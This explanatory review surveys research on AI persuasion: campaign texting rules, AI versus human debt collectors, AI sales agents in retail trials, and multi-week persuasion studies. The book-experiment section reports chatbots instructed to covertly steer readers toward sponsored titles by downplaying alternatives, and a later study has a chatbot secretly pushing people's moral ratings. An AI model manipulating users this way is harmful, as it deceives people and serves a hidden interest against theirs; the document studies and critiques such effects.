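In 2026, the rules on AI texting depended mainly on the state. Campaigns in California and North Dakota had to tell people in the first message if they were talking to a virtual assistant, according to NPR. New Jersey was considering requiring campaigns to disclose when they used generative AI to give voters election information.

No general federal rule covered AI transparency. After a 2024 robocall imitated Joe Biden's voice and told New Hampshire Democrats to skip the primary, the Federal Communications Commission acted against AI-generated voices in such calls, but its action did not cover written messages. KSL reports that 29 states had banned political deepfakes or required campaigns to label them. Those laws cover fabricated images, video and audio, so they don't govern how a chatbot describes a candidate.

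Disclosure depended largely on the vendors and their clients. Convos cofounder Andrew Missey told Campaigns & Elections that the company encouraged campaigns to disclose the AI in the first text. The opening text in Wisconsin used the term "virtual assistant", but some recipients may not have realized this meant a program that would write its own answers.

Disclosure does not satisfy every critic. Josh Justice, who runs the peer-to-peer texting company Peerly, told NPR that a disclaimer helps a lot but that using generative AI to communicate with voters is still unethical. His company sells a competing service, so he also has a commercial reason to object.

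### How people judge AI outreach

People think worse of a campaign that uses AI to contact them, at least when they read a description of the practice. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK. Each participant read about a campaign that wanted to talk with them about a political issue they considered very important. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign aimed to inform or persuade, and whether the participant would talk with a human campaigner or an AI chatbot.

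In both countries, participants judged the AI version less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions. They were also more inclined to avoid future contact with campaigns and had a lower opinion of the organization responsible. An openly persuasive aim had the same five effects, whether or not AI was used.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest the two reactions have different causes. People resist persuasion because they feel someone is trying to limit their freedom to hold an opinion. They may object to AI because they expect anyone who talks to them about politics to mean what they say and be accountable for it. A chatbot that only gives information could still violate that expectation, which would explain why disclosing a harmless purpose doesn't remove the objection.

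The researchers also measured willingness to take part in the conversation and did not find the same consistent penalty for AI, even though participants disliked the idea. This partly fits Missey's report that some Convos users are reluctant to talk with an AI, while others are more inclined to reply and have longer conversations when they know they are texting with one. His evidence is anecdotal, and the people who reply to a disclosed AI don't include those who mind it enough to stay away.

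Nobody in the experiment received a text or talked with a chatbot. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch defend this choice by arguing that most people will learn about AI campaigning from the news, not from using it. That makes the results useful for judging a campaign's reputation, but less useful for predicting whether people will reply. Survey respondents have already stopped to consider the proposed conversation, while someone who receives an unexpected campaign text can delete it without finding out whether a person or an AI would have answered.

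## AI callers who ask borrowers to repay

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares AI and human debt collectors over a full year, using payment records from a large Chinese online lender. The lender knows which day each borrower paid, whereas a campaign can't check how someone voted after reading its texts. Of the cases so far, only this one has all five properties of strong field evidence: a natural setting, two-way conversation, repeated contact, a randomized comparison and an outcome that matters outside the study.

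The study's main weakness is its age. The AI was a scripted phone system, and the last cases in the data entered debt collection before December 2022, about when ChatGPT appeared. The results therefore describe that older system and don't measure what current voice agents can do.

### How the lender collected late payments

The lender makes unsecured loans, mostly at 24 percent annual interest, to young customers. A borrower who misses a monthly payment first gets text messages and app notifications. Phone calls begin on the second day. Three times a day, an automated system dials borrowers who have neither paid nor promised to, and passes answered calls to whichever human caller is free. Between rounds, callers choose whom to call from a list they receive each morning.

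Human callers explain the debt, warn of the consequences and press for a commitment. A caller who gets an explicit promise to pay by the end of the next day keeps the case for that extra day, and earns more if the borrower pays. Unresolved cases without a promise go to a different caller the next morning.

The lender had used AI callers since 2018. Their voice was easy for borrowers to recognize as synthetic. They confirmed the borrower's name, stated the debt and asked for payment within two hours. They then sorted the borrower's answer into one of seven categories, such as agreeing, asking for more time or claiming to have paid already, and replied with a matching script. The scripts were the same no matter how late the payment was.

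The system therefore adapted only in a narrow sense. It could respond to a borrower who was too busy to pay, but not to much that was unexpected. When one borrower mentioned a typhoon that had stranded many people, the AI replied that the loan's funder was pressing for payment. When another borrower's friend said the borrower was in detention for drunk driving, the AI described how to check the due date in the app.

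### Debts on either side of 300 yuan

The lender permanently assigned AI callers to nearly all late debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less of principal remaining. Larger debts went to human callers by day 6 at the latest. The lender never published this rule, and someone who owes 299 yuan should be much like someone who owes 301. If repayment jumps at the cutoff, the type of caller is the likely reason. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

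Choi and colleagues applied it to 1,010,540 cases with between 100 and 500 yuan of principal remaining. Borrowers' age, sex, education and credit scores did not jump at the cutoff, but repayment did. After 30 days, AI callers had recovered 73.3 percent of the overdue amount and human callers 82.4 percent. After a year, the figures were 82.8 and 87.5 percent. (The calculation gives slightly less weight to money that arrives later.)

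What callers said doesn't explain the whole gap between AI and humans. During the first 25 days, humans called two to four times as often as the AI. By day 15, about a third of human calls went to the borrower's "emergency contacts", usually parents or colleagues, compared with 2 percent of AI calls. On days 2 and 3, however, the measured gap understates the difference between AI and humans, because AI callers also handled about 80 percent of the debts just above the cutoff.

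### Four days of AI calls

The randomized experiment tested the narrower question of whether it matters who makes the first few calls. Each month the lender randomly selected a tenth of the larger debts whose borrowers had fallen behind for the second time, and randomly divided them into two groups. In one group, AI called borrowers from day 2 to day 5 and humans took over on day 6. In the other, humans made all the calls. The experiment covered 147,424 cases.

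| Days past due | Small debts: AI throughout, compared with humans from day 6 at the latest (pp) | Randomized debts: AI for four days, compared with humans throughout (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3.8 | −8.8 |
| 5 | −5.0 | −12.1 |
| 10 | −7.8 | −2.3 |
| 30 | −9.2 | −0.8 |
| 360 | −4.6 | −0.7 |

On day 2, AI callers recovered 18.0 percent of the overdue amount, a third less than the 26.8 percent humans recovered. The gap grew until day 5, then mostly closed within days of humans taking over. After a year, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid slightly less, 80.2 percent compared with 80.9 percent for those called first by humans.

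That difference of 0.7 percentage points is the "1%" in the paper's abstract. It is too large to be chance (the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 1.0), but the amount of money is small. The average overdue payment was 1,523 yuan, so the lender lost about 10 yuan ($1.50) per borrower.

AI calls also cost almost nothing to make. After Choi and colleagues subtracted human callers' salaries, they could no longer detect a one-year difference between AI and human callers for small debts, or for the randomized debts when each counted equally. When they weighted the randomized debts by the amount overdue, the AI was still 0.4 points behind. They did not count the cost of developing the software or of recruiting and managing more than 2,000 callers.

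### Later payments

The larger long-run difference was in payments that weren't yet due when the AI called. Of the borrowers the AI had called first, 62.7 percent missed the next monthly payment, compared with 60.4 percent of those called only by humans. The AI-first group was also 1.1 to 2.2 percentage points more likely to miss each of the following eleven payments.

Early results can therefore make AI callers seem either worse or better than they prove to be over a year. A lender that judged the AI by its first day would have expected to lose a third of its collections, but nearly all of that money was only late. A lender that checked the original debt after a month would have seen almost no loss and missed the late payments still to come.

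Choi and colleagues attribute the missed payments to alienation from the company. They doubt that borrowers concluded from the AI calls that the lender wasn't serious, because months of human calls should have corrected that impression. However, the lender's rules complicate this argument. Borrowers who fell behind again kept their original assignment, so the AI-first group got AI calls first again. Since about 60 percent of borrowers missed the next payment, many in that group probably went through several rounds of AI calls during the year. Only the first of the twelve later payments avoids this problem, because it fell due before a second round could begin. The 2.3-point difference for that payment is the best evidence of a lasting effect from the first four days.

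The lasting gap in the original debt is harder to explain this way, since it had nearly reached its final size by day 30. Choi and colleagues tested whether any weak start would leave such a gap by looking at borrowers whose first human call came on a weekend or from an inexperienced caller. Both groups initially paid less but caught up within days. This suggests that AI calls do some harm beyond that of a weak start, but the test is weak. The weekend shortfall peaked at 1.7 points, compared with 12.1 for the AI. If the same fraction had lasted a year as with the AI, the remaining gap would have been about 0.1 points, far too small for the test to detect. Choi and colleagues accept that an equally ineffective human might have done the same damage.

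The Chinese results don't show whether the AI's calls did harm, because no group went without calls. Human calls may instead have done some good that the AI's calls did not. *Personal Communication in an Automated World* (2025), a study of delinquent bank customers by Christine Laudenbach and Stephan Siegel, found that borrowers who spoke with a bank agent were less likely to fall behind again than those who did not. The lender's loss is the same under either explanation, but only harm from the AI's calls would mean that a lender does better to make no call than to have an AI make it.

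### Whether a promise to a machine binds less

People generally dislike breaking promises, and Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise to a machine may feel less binding. They examined the first call that each borrower in the randomized experiment answered on day 2. About 65 percent of borrowers who spoke to a human promised to pay, compared with 44 percent of those who spoke to the AI. Borrowers who promised a human were also more likely to pay the same day (54 percent, compared with 34 percent of those who promised the AI), even though the AI had usually asked for the money within two hours.

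Among borrowers who answered the call, 45 percent of those called by a human paid that day, compared with 27 percent of those called by the AI. More of this gap comes from borrowers breaking promises to the AI more often than from their making fewer promises to it. If the AI had secured as many promises as the humans did, and borrowers had kept them at the AI's usual rate, 30 percent would have paid. If it had secured no extra promises but borrowers had kept them as reliably as promises to humans, 36 percent would have paid.

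This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because borrowers chose whether to promise. Promises made to human callers and to the AI may also have differed from the start. Human callers had to hear an explicit commitment before recording a promise and lost 300 yuan in pay if they recorded one falsely, whereas the AI sometimes moved on after an "uh-huh". A research assistant read 100 calls that the AI had labelled as promises and found a promise in 84 of them. Human callers also followed up sooner, typically about an hour and a half after a promise, while the AI took more than three and a half hours.

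The AI's upgrades provide evidence against the simplest form of the theory, that more promises bring in more money. The lender ran old and new versions at the same time and randomly assigned cases to them. The share of borrowers who promised to repay was about 12 percentage points higher with the fourth version than with the first, but the share of debt recovered on day 2 was only 2.3 points higher. With the fifth version, the share who promised was about 11 points lower than with the fourth, but recovery was, if anything, slightly higher. The comparison isn't conclusive because each version may have labelled promises differently. The gain from the fourth version also disappeared soon after humans took over.

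Other explanations cover only part of the gap. Longer waits between the AI's calls account for about 1.7 of the 8.8 points on day 2. Calls to relatives and colleagues also contributed. After the lender stopped making these calls before day 5, starting in April 2022, the AI's shortfall through day 4 fell from 13.3 points to 9.4. The AI's conversations were usually shorter, which could mean that it held people's attention less well, but it also won 22 points fewer promises in the first calls of the morning, when its conversations were longer than the human callers'.

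The experiment can't separate the effect of being a machine from the effect of being bad at the job, because the AI was obviously both. Choi and colleagues cite an earlier study by Luo and others in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient humans did when they didn't disclose that they were machines. When they disclosed it at the start of the call, their success rate fell by 80 percent. That supports the idea that people respond to knowing the caller is a machine, although accepting an attractive loan is much easier than repaying an overdue one.

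Laboratory games with newer AI systems have produced conflicting results. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), 1,152 people played games in which both players gain from cooperating but each can gain more by betraying the other. They exchanged messages first and knew whether their partner was a machine. People broke 45 percent of the cooperation agreements they made with other people and 57 to 79 percent of those they made with AI agents, depending on the agent's personality. Agents with a "fair" personality still got people to cooperate about as often as other humans did, partly because they reached more agreements.

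*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) found no such penalty. Its 234 participants played the same kind of game repeatedly, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Chatting before the first round raised cooperation with the AI from 49 to 84 percent. When people could chat before every round, they cooperated at least as much with the AI as with another person. Players who said they would cooperate did so 94 to 98 percent of the time, although that figure includes promises by both people and the AI.

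The difference may lie in what happens after a broken promise. Anwar and Georgalos's players faced the same partner again and could lose from betraying it, whereas Wang and colleagues gave people a new partner each round, so they had little reason besides conscience to keep their word. Debt collection has elements of both. The lender can punish a borrower who doesn't pay, but the penalties are the same whether the borrower broke a promise to a human or to a machine. If borrowers are more likely to keep a promise to a human, the reason would have to be guilt or embarrassment.

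*AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026), a survey experiment with 3,514 people in eleven European countries, is consistent with this evidence. Participants considered human collectors fairer than AI ones and more likely to make them want to reciprocate, but also felt more stigma when dealing with humans. Trust in the two did not differ. The study measured perceptions rather than payments, but it suggests that what makes AI calls less effective may also make them less unpleasant.

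### What has replaced the scripted callers

Voice agents built on language models now call borrowers to ask for repayment, but no published field trial appears to have randomly assigned borrowers to either an AI or a human caller and then tracked repayment. *AI debt collector rakes in R10m per month* (Cline, 2026) reports that a South African firm's AI made more than 1.8 million calls in one month, but the firm's figures have no comparison group.

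The available research tests other things. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) found that models in simulated negotiations conceded too much compared with human negotiators. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) tested whether a Thai voice agent followed legally required steps, such as confirming the debtor's identity before mentioning the debt. The agent can speak only sentences from an approved list, so a lender that uses such a system gives up much of a language model's ability to adapt.

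The closest large field experiment with modern voice agents concerns hiring. *Voice AI in Firms* (Henkel, 2026) reports that among 70,000 job applicants, those interviewed by an AI were 12 percent more likely to get an offer than those interviewed by a human recruiter. Current agents can evidently hold a useful phone conversation, which removes one of the old system's handicaps. But job applicants want the call to go well, and the interviewer asks them for information, not money. A current model did raise more money than professional fundraisers in the paid charity experiment, so the old debt collection result may well not hold for newer systems.

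According to PYMNTS's *What Happens When a Borrower Tells AI ‘Still Too Much’?* (2026), lenders now let borrowers ask an AI for more time or smaller payments, and staff review cases where borrowers still can't afford the new terms. The Chinese system could offer little more than a few extra hours to pay. An AI that can lower monthly payments may recover more over a year because borrowers can afford them, even if it is no more persuasive.

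## AI sales agents on shopping sites

Online retailers have run the largest randomized trials of conversational AI. They can assign each visitor to a version of their site and measure the results from order records, so adding another million people takes little extra work. Retailers care about sales, but sales measure persuasion only indirectly, since they also reflect any help the agent gives.

### Phone sales before language models

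The best-known early experiment, which Choi and colleagues cite in their debt collection study, tested sales calls for loan renewals. In *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a highly structured call from either a chatbot or a human worker. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones, but telling customers before the conversation that they were talking to a chatbot cut purchase rates by more than 79.7 percent.

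Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, had shorter calls, and found the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The loss was smaller when the disclosure came later in the call or the customer had used AI before. These were unrequested calls from a system older than today's language models, so the size of the loss is a poor guide to how disclosure affects shoppers who open a chat themselves in 2026.

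### A chatbot for shoppers with a question

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomized experiments on a retail platform that serves more than 100 countries. One tested a language-model chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before a purchase. The experiment ran in September and October 2023 and covered 44,614 shoppers who had contacted customer service about a product the platform itself sold.

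About two thirds of the shoppers reached the chatbot, which could discuss features, prices, stock and delivery in many languages at any hour. The others got an automatic message that no service was available. The platform normally did this because it reserved its human agents for problems after a purchase.

The chatbot raised average spending per shopper from about $1.69 to $1.96, or 16.3 percent (95 percent interval roughly 5 to 28 percent). The share of shoppers who bought anything rose from about 6.0 to 7.3 percent. Spending per buyer did not rise detectably, so the gain came from more people buying.

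Shoppers who ask a question and learn that nobody will answer may leave in annoyance, in which case part of the 16.3 percent reflects sales lost because of the automatic message. Fang and colleagues therefore also compared the chatbot with human agents and found no significant difference in spending or in the share of shoppers who bought. Their figures imply that human agents raised the share of buyers by about 23 percent over the automatic message, slightly more than the chatbot did.

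Spending was highest when the chatbot passed unresolved questions to a human. It was 25 percent higher than with no service and 11.5 percent higher than with human agents alone, though the second difference could be due to chance.

All these results apply to people who had already written to customer service, a small and unusually interested group. Three of the five researchers also worked for the platform during the project, two as consultants and one as an employee.

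### The trial on 100 websites

AISO Boost ran the largest of these trials to test Javo, a sales agent it sells and operates. Tannenbaum, the company's founder and chief executive, described the trial in *Selling in the Wild* (2026). The paper reports no study registration, independent statistical review or external ethics approval, and many of the participating sites came through the company's clients and contacts.

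The company made Javo by further training an openly available language model on 4.6 million conversations in which people wanted to buy, book or choose a provider. Part of the training compared replies at similar points in different conversations and favoured those followed by progress, such as a booking, over those followed by the customer stalling or leaving.

From May through September 2026, the trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to 100 sites either to Javo, to an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.2, or to no agent. The sites included 60 shops, 25 travel businesses and 15 service providers. On the 20 sites where staff already answered chats, some visitors got those staff instead. Both AI agents introduced themselves as AI. A chat button appeared on every page, and a greeting popped up after 25 seconds on pages for particular products, rooms or services.

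| Javo compared with | Who counts | Outcome | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | Everyone assigned | Revenue per visitor | +10.0% | 5.1 to 14.9 |
| GPT-5.2 agent | Everyone assigned | Revenue per visitor | +16.9% | 11.2 to 22.6 |
| GPT-5.2 agent | People who sent a message | Share who converted | +21.6% | 16.9 to 26.3 |
| Human staff | People who sent a message | Share who converted (11.26% against 11.20%) | +0.5% | −5.0 to 6.0 |

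"Converted" means that the person placed an order, made a booking or became a qualified sales lead.

The two comparisons with GPT-5.2 are hard to reconcile. Visitors who never sent a message saw the same page with either agent, so the entire 16.9 percent difference in revenue has to come from the 8 percent who did. If those people converted 21.6 percent more often and their orders stayed the same size, they would have to bring in about 78 percent of all revenue. The trial's planners assumed they would be about 29 percent of buyers. Larger orders could explain some of the difference.

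The revenue figures also imply that the sites earned about 6 percent less with the GPT-5.2 agent than with no agent, which would be surprising because most visitors ignored the chatbot. If Javo's lead over GPT-5.2 were nearer 6 percent than 17, both oddities would disappear. The design is sensible and the headline gain of 10.0 percent is plausible, but the estimate comes from the product's seller, and outsiders cannot yet check the data.

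### Everyone assigned and everyone who chatted

The 10.0 percent is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes the roughly 92 percent of Javo's visitors who never wrote to it. Random assignment protects this comparison from selection bias, and the comparison estimates what the site owner wants to know, which is how much the agent adds to revenue.

Companies often publicize a different number. Amazon, for example, says that customers who use its shopping assistant are over 60 percent more likely to buy something on that shopping trip. Fortune (2025) reported that Amazon expected the assistant to add more than $10 billion a year in sales, and Modern Retail (2026) later put the figure at nearly $12 billion. *Amazon customers are embracing Alexa for Shopping* (Wassel, 2026) reports that the assistant's active users nearly doubled in the second quarter of 2026.

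But people who consult the assistant may already be closer to buying, so they could buy 60 percent more often even if the assistant had no effect. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026) found this kind of selection at Ctrip, China's largest online travel platform, where people with an established relationship with the platform were the most likely to adopt its assistant.

Comparing only the visitors who chatted is safe if the assigned agent could not have influenced who chatted. Javo and GPT-5.2 meet this condition because the button and greeting were identical, and visitors sent their first message before either model had written anything. Almost the same share of visitors sent a message, 8.07 percent for Javo and 8.06 percent for GPT-5.2.

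The comparison with human staff may involve different kinds of visitors, because one chat window announced an AI and the other showed an employee's first name. Only 5.80 percent of visitors in the human group sent a message. That rate is hard to compare with Javo's, because it includes hours when the staff were away and Javo's covers all 100 sites.

If the same gap existed while staff were on duty, about 28 percent of the people who wrote to Javo would not have written to a human. Javo's conversion rate among the others could then be anywhere from zero, if the extra people included all of its buyers, to 15.7 percent, far above the staff's rate, if none of the extra people bought anything. Tannenbaum planned to report limits of this kind and a comparison of everyone assigned, but the published results contain neither. The near tie between 11.26 and 11.20 percent therefore doesn't show that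 Javo and the staff would sell equally well to the same customers.

The comparison between Javo and the staff also doesn't show that the disclosure penalty has vanished since 2019. Shoppers who dislike talking to machines can ignore the chat button and never enter the comparison, whereas Luo and colleagues called customers who had not asked to talk to anyone. Javo cost 6 cents per conversation and the staff cost $3.40, a much clearer difference than the one in sales.

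Dividing the overall gain by the share who chatted can also mislead. Tannenbaum does this as an illustration and gets 124 percent, but warns that it is not a causal effect. In an invented example, 1,000 visitors spend an average of $1 each without the agent and $1.10 with it. If all of the extra $100 comes from the 81 who chat, each of them spends about $1.24 more. That is a 124 percent rise if they would otherwise have spent the average $1, but only 25 percent if they were keen shoppers who would have spent $5.

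### Persuasion and service

None of these sales figures separates persuasion from service. An agent can sell more by answering a question, finding a suitable product, clearing up an unfounded doubt, or pressuring someone to buy when they would rather wait.

Two of the other experiments by Fang and colleagues suggest that information alone can increase sales. Using AI to interpret and translate shoppers' search queries raised sales by 2.9 percent without presenting any argument for a product. AI-written product descriptions raised sales by 6.5 percent where the existing text had fewer than 50 words, but had no significant effect where it was longer. If persuasive wording had been the main cause, sales should also have risen where the existing text was longer. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot had informed shoppers or pressured them to buy, because the platform withheld the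 transcripts for privacy reasons.

The comparison between Javo and GPT-5.2 comes closer to isolating sales skill. Both agents had the same product data, tools and basic instructions, and GPT-5.2 also had advice written by a sales trainer. Javo's higher conversion rate should therefore come from how it handled the conversation. It proposed a concrete next step in 88 percent of conversations, compared with 68 percent for GPT-5.2, and resolved an objection in 60 percent, compared with 39 percent. But it also asked what the customer needed before recommending anything more often than GPT-5.2 did (82 percent, compared with 61 percent), which is good service as much as salesmanship.

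The trial did not vary these behaviours separately, and Tannenbaum (2026) acknowledges in *ChatGPT Can't Sell* that it does not identify the mechanism. The paper also reports a pilot with five invented shopping problems. A model told to act as a sales representative proposed a next step in all five, compared with two under ordinary assistant instructions. It made a clear choice of product in three of the five under both sets of instructions. Five cases prove little, but they illustrate how an agent can become pushier without giving better advice.

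Returns and complaints provide some evidence of how an AI sales agent persuades people. They should rise if the agent pressures people into buying things they don't want, and fall if it gives better advice. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistant in Online Shopping* reports a randomized trial on a livestream shopping platform in which access to an AI assistant raised sales by 3.00 percent and cut the return rate by 12.55 percent. Pressure would not easily explain higher sales together with a lower return rate.

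The other trials found no deterioration. Fang and colleagues tracked returns for a year and found no significant increase with the chatbot, and customer ratings were, if anything, slightly better. With Javo, customers returned 4.0 percent of orders, compared with 4.1 percent without an agent, and complaints were also slightly lower.

Returns are an imperfect measure of regret, because a disappointed customer may decide that sending a $10 purchase back to another country is not worth the effort. Asking buyers a month later whether they would make the same choice again would capture more of this regret, as would checking whether they came back to the shop.

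Some sales can also be ones that would have happened without the agent, at another time or place. Someone who planned to buy headphones in November may buy them in October after a helpful chat. A trial that ends in October counts this as a gain, although the shop only got the money sooner. Detecting this takes long follow-up, as in the debt collection experiment. The shop could stop offering the agent and keep tracking both groups. If the group that had the agent then bought less than the comparison group, some of its earlier purchases had only happened sooner than they otherwise would have.

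Purchases taken from a competitor benefit the shop, but they don't mean that people are buying more overall. Neither Fang and colleagues nor Tannenbaum could follow customers to other sites. Fang and colleagues checked for lost sales elsewhere on the platform in the search and description experiments and found no significant effect, but they had no data to test whether customers had only changed when they bought.

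### Steering readers toward sponsored books

Salvi and colleagues avoided much of this ambiguity by randomly choosing which products to promote. Their 2,012 participants, American e-book readers recruited through Prolific, browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and each picked one to receive. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books each person saw and labelled them as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better suited to the reader on average, so if people picked them much more than 20 percent of the time, the promotion must be the cause.

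Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running one of five current models. In the table's last column, "after the reveal" means after the researchers explained the experiment and identified the sponsored books.

| Version | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after the reveal (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 |
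| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 |

The neutral chatbot did not significantly outperform the search page, so most of the effect came from the instruction to persuade rather than from conversation itself. Chatbots given that instruction praised the sponsored books and played down the alternatives by adding caveats or describing them without enthusiasm. These two ways of playing down the alternatives had the strongest association with success, but the association may not be causal because the models chose when to use them.

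Few participants noticed that the chatbot was promoting certain books. Bias was reported by 22.3 percent of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot and 14.6 percent of those who talked to the one that hid its aim. Those who noticed were usually right about which books it was promoting. The detection score is the average share of correct answers when participants named the books they thought the system had favoured, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

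Labels and a warning reduced the share of people who picked a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. The data are also compatible with a reduction of about 12 points, so they don't show that labels are useless. The labelled and unlabelled versions ran about three weeks apart, which makes this comparison less reliable than one between people assigned at the same time.

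After picking a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Across the five versions, between 30.3 and 38.7 percent kept the book, with no significant differences. The chatbots therefore changed which book people picked without detectably changing how many preferred their book to the dollar. Salvi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the chatbots created genuine conviction. A simpler explanation is that the catalogue came from readers' lists of the best books of the decade, so a promoted book was often about as good as the one the person would otherwise have picked. An agent that promoted a bad product, such as a poor mattress, might cause much more regret.

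Some participants showed regret once they learned what had happened. In the persuasion versions, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. Online shoppers rarely get such an explanation, so a shop's records would not show this kind of regret.

The steady return rates in the field trials are therefore decent evidence that the agents didn't pressure many people into buying things they didn't want, but poor evidence about whether the agents steered them from one acceptable product to another. An agent that favoured the products with the highest profit margins could leave total orders, returns and ratings unchanged while costing customers money. A retailer could measure such steering by randomly varying which products its agent favours and comparing their sales, as the book experiment did, but none of these field trials tested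 for it.

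## Studies that follow the same people over days or weeks

Many people talk to the same chatbot every day. Whether this gives the chatbot more influence depends on how much each conversation changes a person's views and how much of that change lasts until the next one. Each conversation might shift their views by the same amount, so the effect keeps growing. Each might add less than the one before, so the effect levels off. Or the effect might fade between conversations, so the person starts each one with nearly the same views as before.

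### How weekly measurements could tell these patterns apart

In an invented example, people have one persuasive conversation a week for four weeks. The first conversation moves their views 4 points on a 0 to 100 scale, compared with a group that has neutral conversations. Researchers ask for everyone's views right after each session and again a week later.

| What happens | Effect right after sessions 1 to 4 | Effect one week after each session |
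|---|---|---|
| Every session adds 4 points and nothing fades | 4, 8, 12, 16 | 4, 8, 12, 16 |
| Each session adds half as much as the last and nothing fades | 4, 6, 7, 7.5 | 4, 6, 7, 7.5 |
| Every session adds 4 points and half the total fades within a week | 4, 6, 7, 7.5 | 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 |
| Every session adds 4 points and all of it fades within a week | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The two middle rows are identical right after each session. A researcher who surveyed people only then could not tell whether the later conversations were adding less or were working as well as before but replacing an effect that had faded between sessions. The difference matters once the conversations stop, because the effect stays at 7.5 points in the first case but soon falls to almost nothing in the second.

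Fading also limits how far an effect can build up. If every session adds *g* points and a share *r* of the total survives until the next one, the effect can never exceed *g* ÷ (1 − *r*), which is 8 points in the third row. In the 2025 British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40 percent of the effect remained after a month. If fading is steady, that means about 80 percent survives each week, and weekly conversations that all worked as well as the first could build up to about five times the effect of one. A 10-point effect would grow to 50 points, which is hard to believe, so later conversations about the same issue almost certainly add less.

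Effects also don't seem to fade steadily. At that rate, no more than about 1 percent of an effect would remain after five months, yet Hackenburg and colleagues still found 14 percent after five to ten months in the expert persuader experiments. Perhaps most of an effect disappears quickly and a small part lasts. Repeated conversations could then build up the lasting part, even if most of each one's effect is gone by the next.

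Shorter experiments suggest why later attempts might add less. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) tracked people's positions during single conversations with a language model and found that changes became rarer as the conversation went on. After about 20 turns, most people no longer changed their position. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), models that argued for wrong answers became less persuasive over a series of questions, but truthful models did not. Each question was new, so people had probably become warier of the persuader rather than tired of an issue. A persuader that returns every week may face both wariness and fatigue with the issue.

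The weekly surveys in the eight-week stealth experiment by Velez and colleagues showed no upward trend, but most participants had received too little argument for much of an effect to build up.

### Four weekly arguments in Italy

Talk2AI, a four-week Italian study by Carrillo and colleagues, has a schedule much like the one in the example. Its 770 participants produced 30,800 turns of conversation. Throughout the study, each person discussed one topic (climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation) with one randomly assigned model (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek-chat V3 or Mistral Large).

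Carrillo and colleagues designed the sessions to produce an argument. Participants had to write at least 50 words in their first message, and on-screen cards encouraged them to demand details, offer counterarguments and question the chatbot's certainty. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to point out fallacies in the first message, and then to keep its replies to about 100 words and never let the participant change the subject. They didn't assign it a conclusion to defend, so the study concerns changes of mind in any direction.

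Before each conversation, participants answered questions about their personality, their enjoyment of difficult thinking and their trust in language models. Afterwards they rated, from 1 to 100, how convinced they were of their initial arguments, how much the conversation had changed their opinion and how human the chatbot had seemed. They also split the hypothetical 100 euros with a charity and wrote at least 50 words about their current view.

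These questions make it hard to add up opinion change over the four weeks. Someone who reports a change of 30 every week may have moved steadily in one direction or gone back and forth. By the third week, "initial arguments" could mean the ones from that day or the ones from the first session. Because participants answered these questions only after each conversation, their answers can't distinguish smaller changes in later conversations from changes that faded between sessions. But participants rated their trust before each conversation, so any increase they reported had already lasted a week.

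A sample record in the paper shows another difficulty. The participant reported being 100 percent convinced of the initial arguments but rated the change in opinion at 50. The written answer reads like an encyclopedia entry on climate change, with bullet points, so some participants may have pasted in text to reach the 50-word minimum.

Carrillo and colleagues released the data for other researchers to analyse and did not estimate any persuasive effects. They checked that the questionnaires on trust and thinking measured the same thing in all four weeks, and concluded that scores from different weeks are comparable. The data are therefore best suited to comparing how trust developed with each of the four models.

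### Moral judgments two weeks after one conversation

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of a single round of persuasion after two weeks. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 young adults rated the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale. Each participant then discussed four cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral subjects. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated the cases again.

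When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating among those 47 fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, which happened with only 26 of them, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 right after the conversation and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of the neutral cases hardly changed. Views on how severely to punish the acts did not change consistently.

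Teng and colleagues detected no fading over the two weeks. They describe the effects as growing stronger, but neither later change was statistically significant. Some fading could easily have gone unnoticed in a group this small. At the steady rate calculated from the British experiments, a little over 60 percent of an effect would remain after two weeks, which would be hard to distinguish from 100 percent with 47 people.

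The way the chatbot chose its side is a bigger problem. It argued for leniency if the person's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. People who give an unusually high or low answer tend to give a less extreme one next time, even if nobody has argued with them. This regression to the mean would look just like successful persuasion here.

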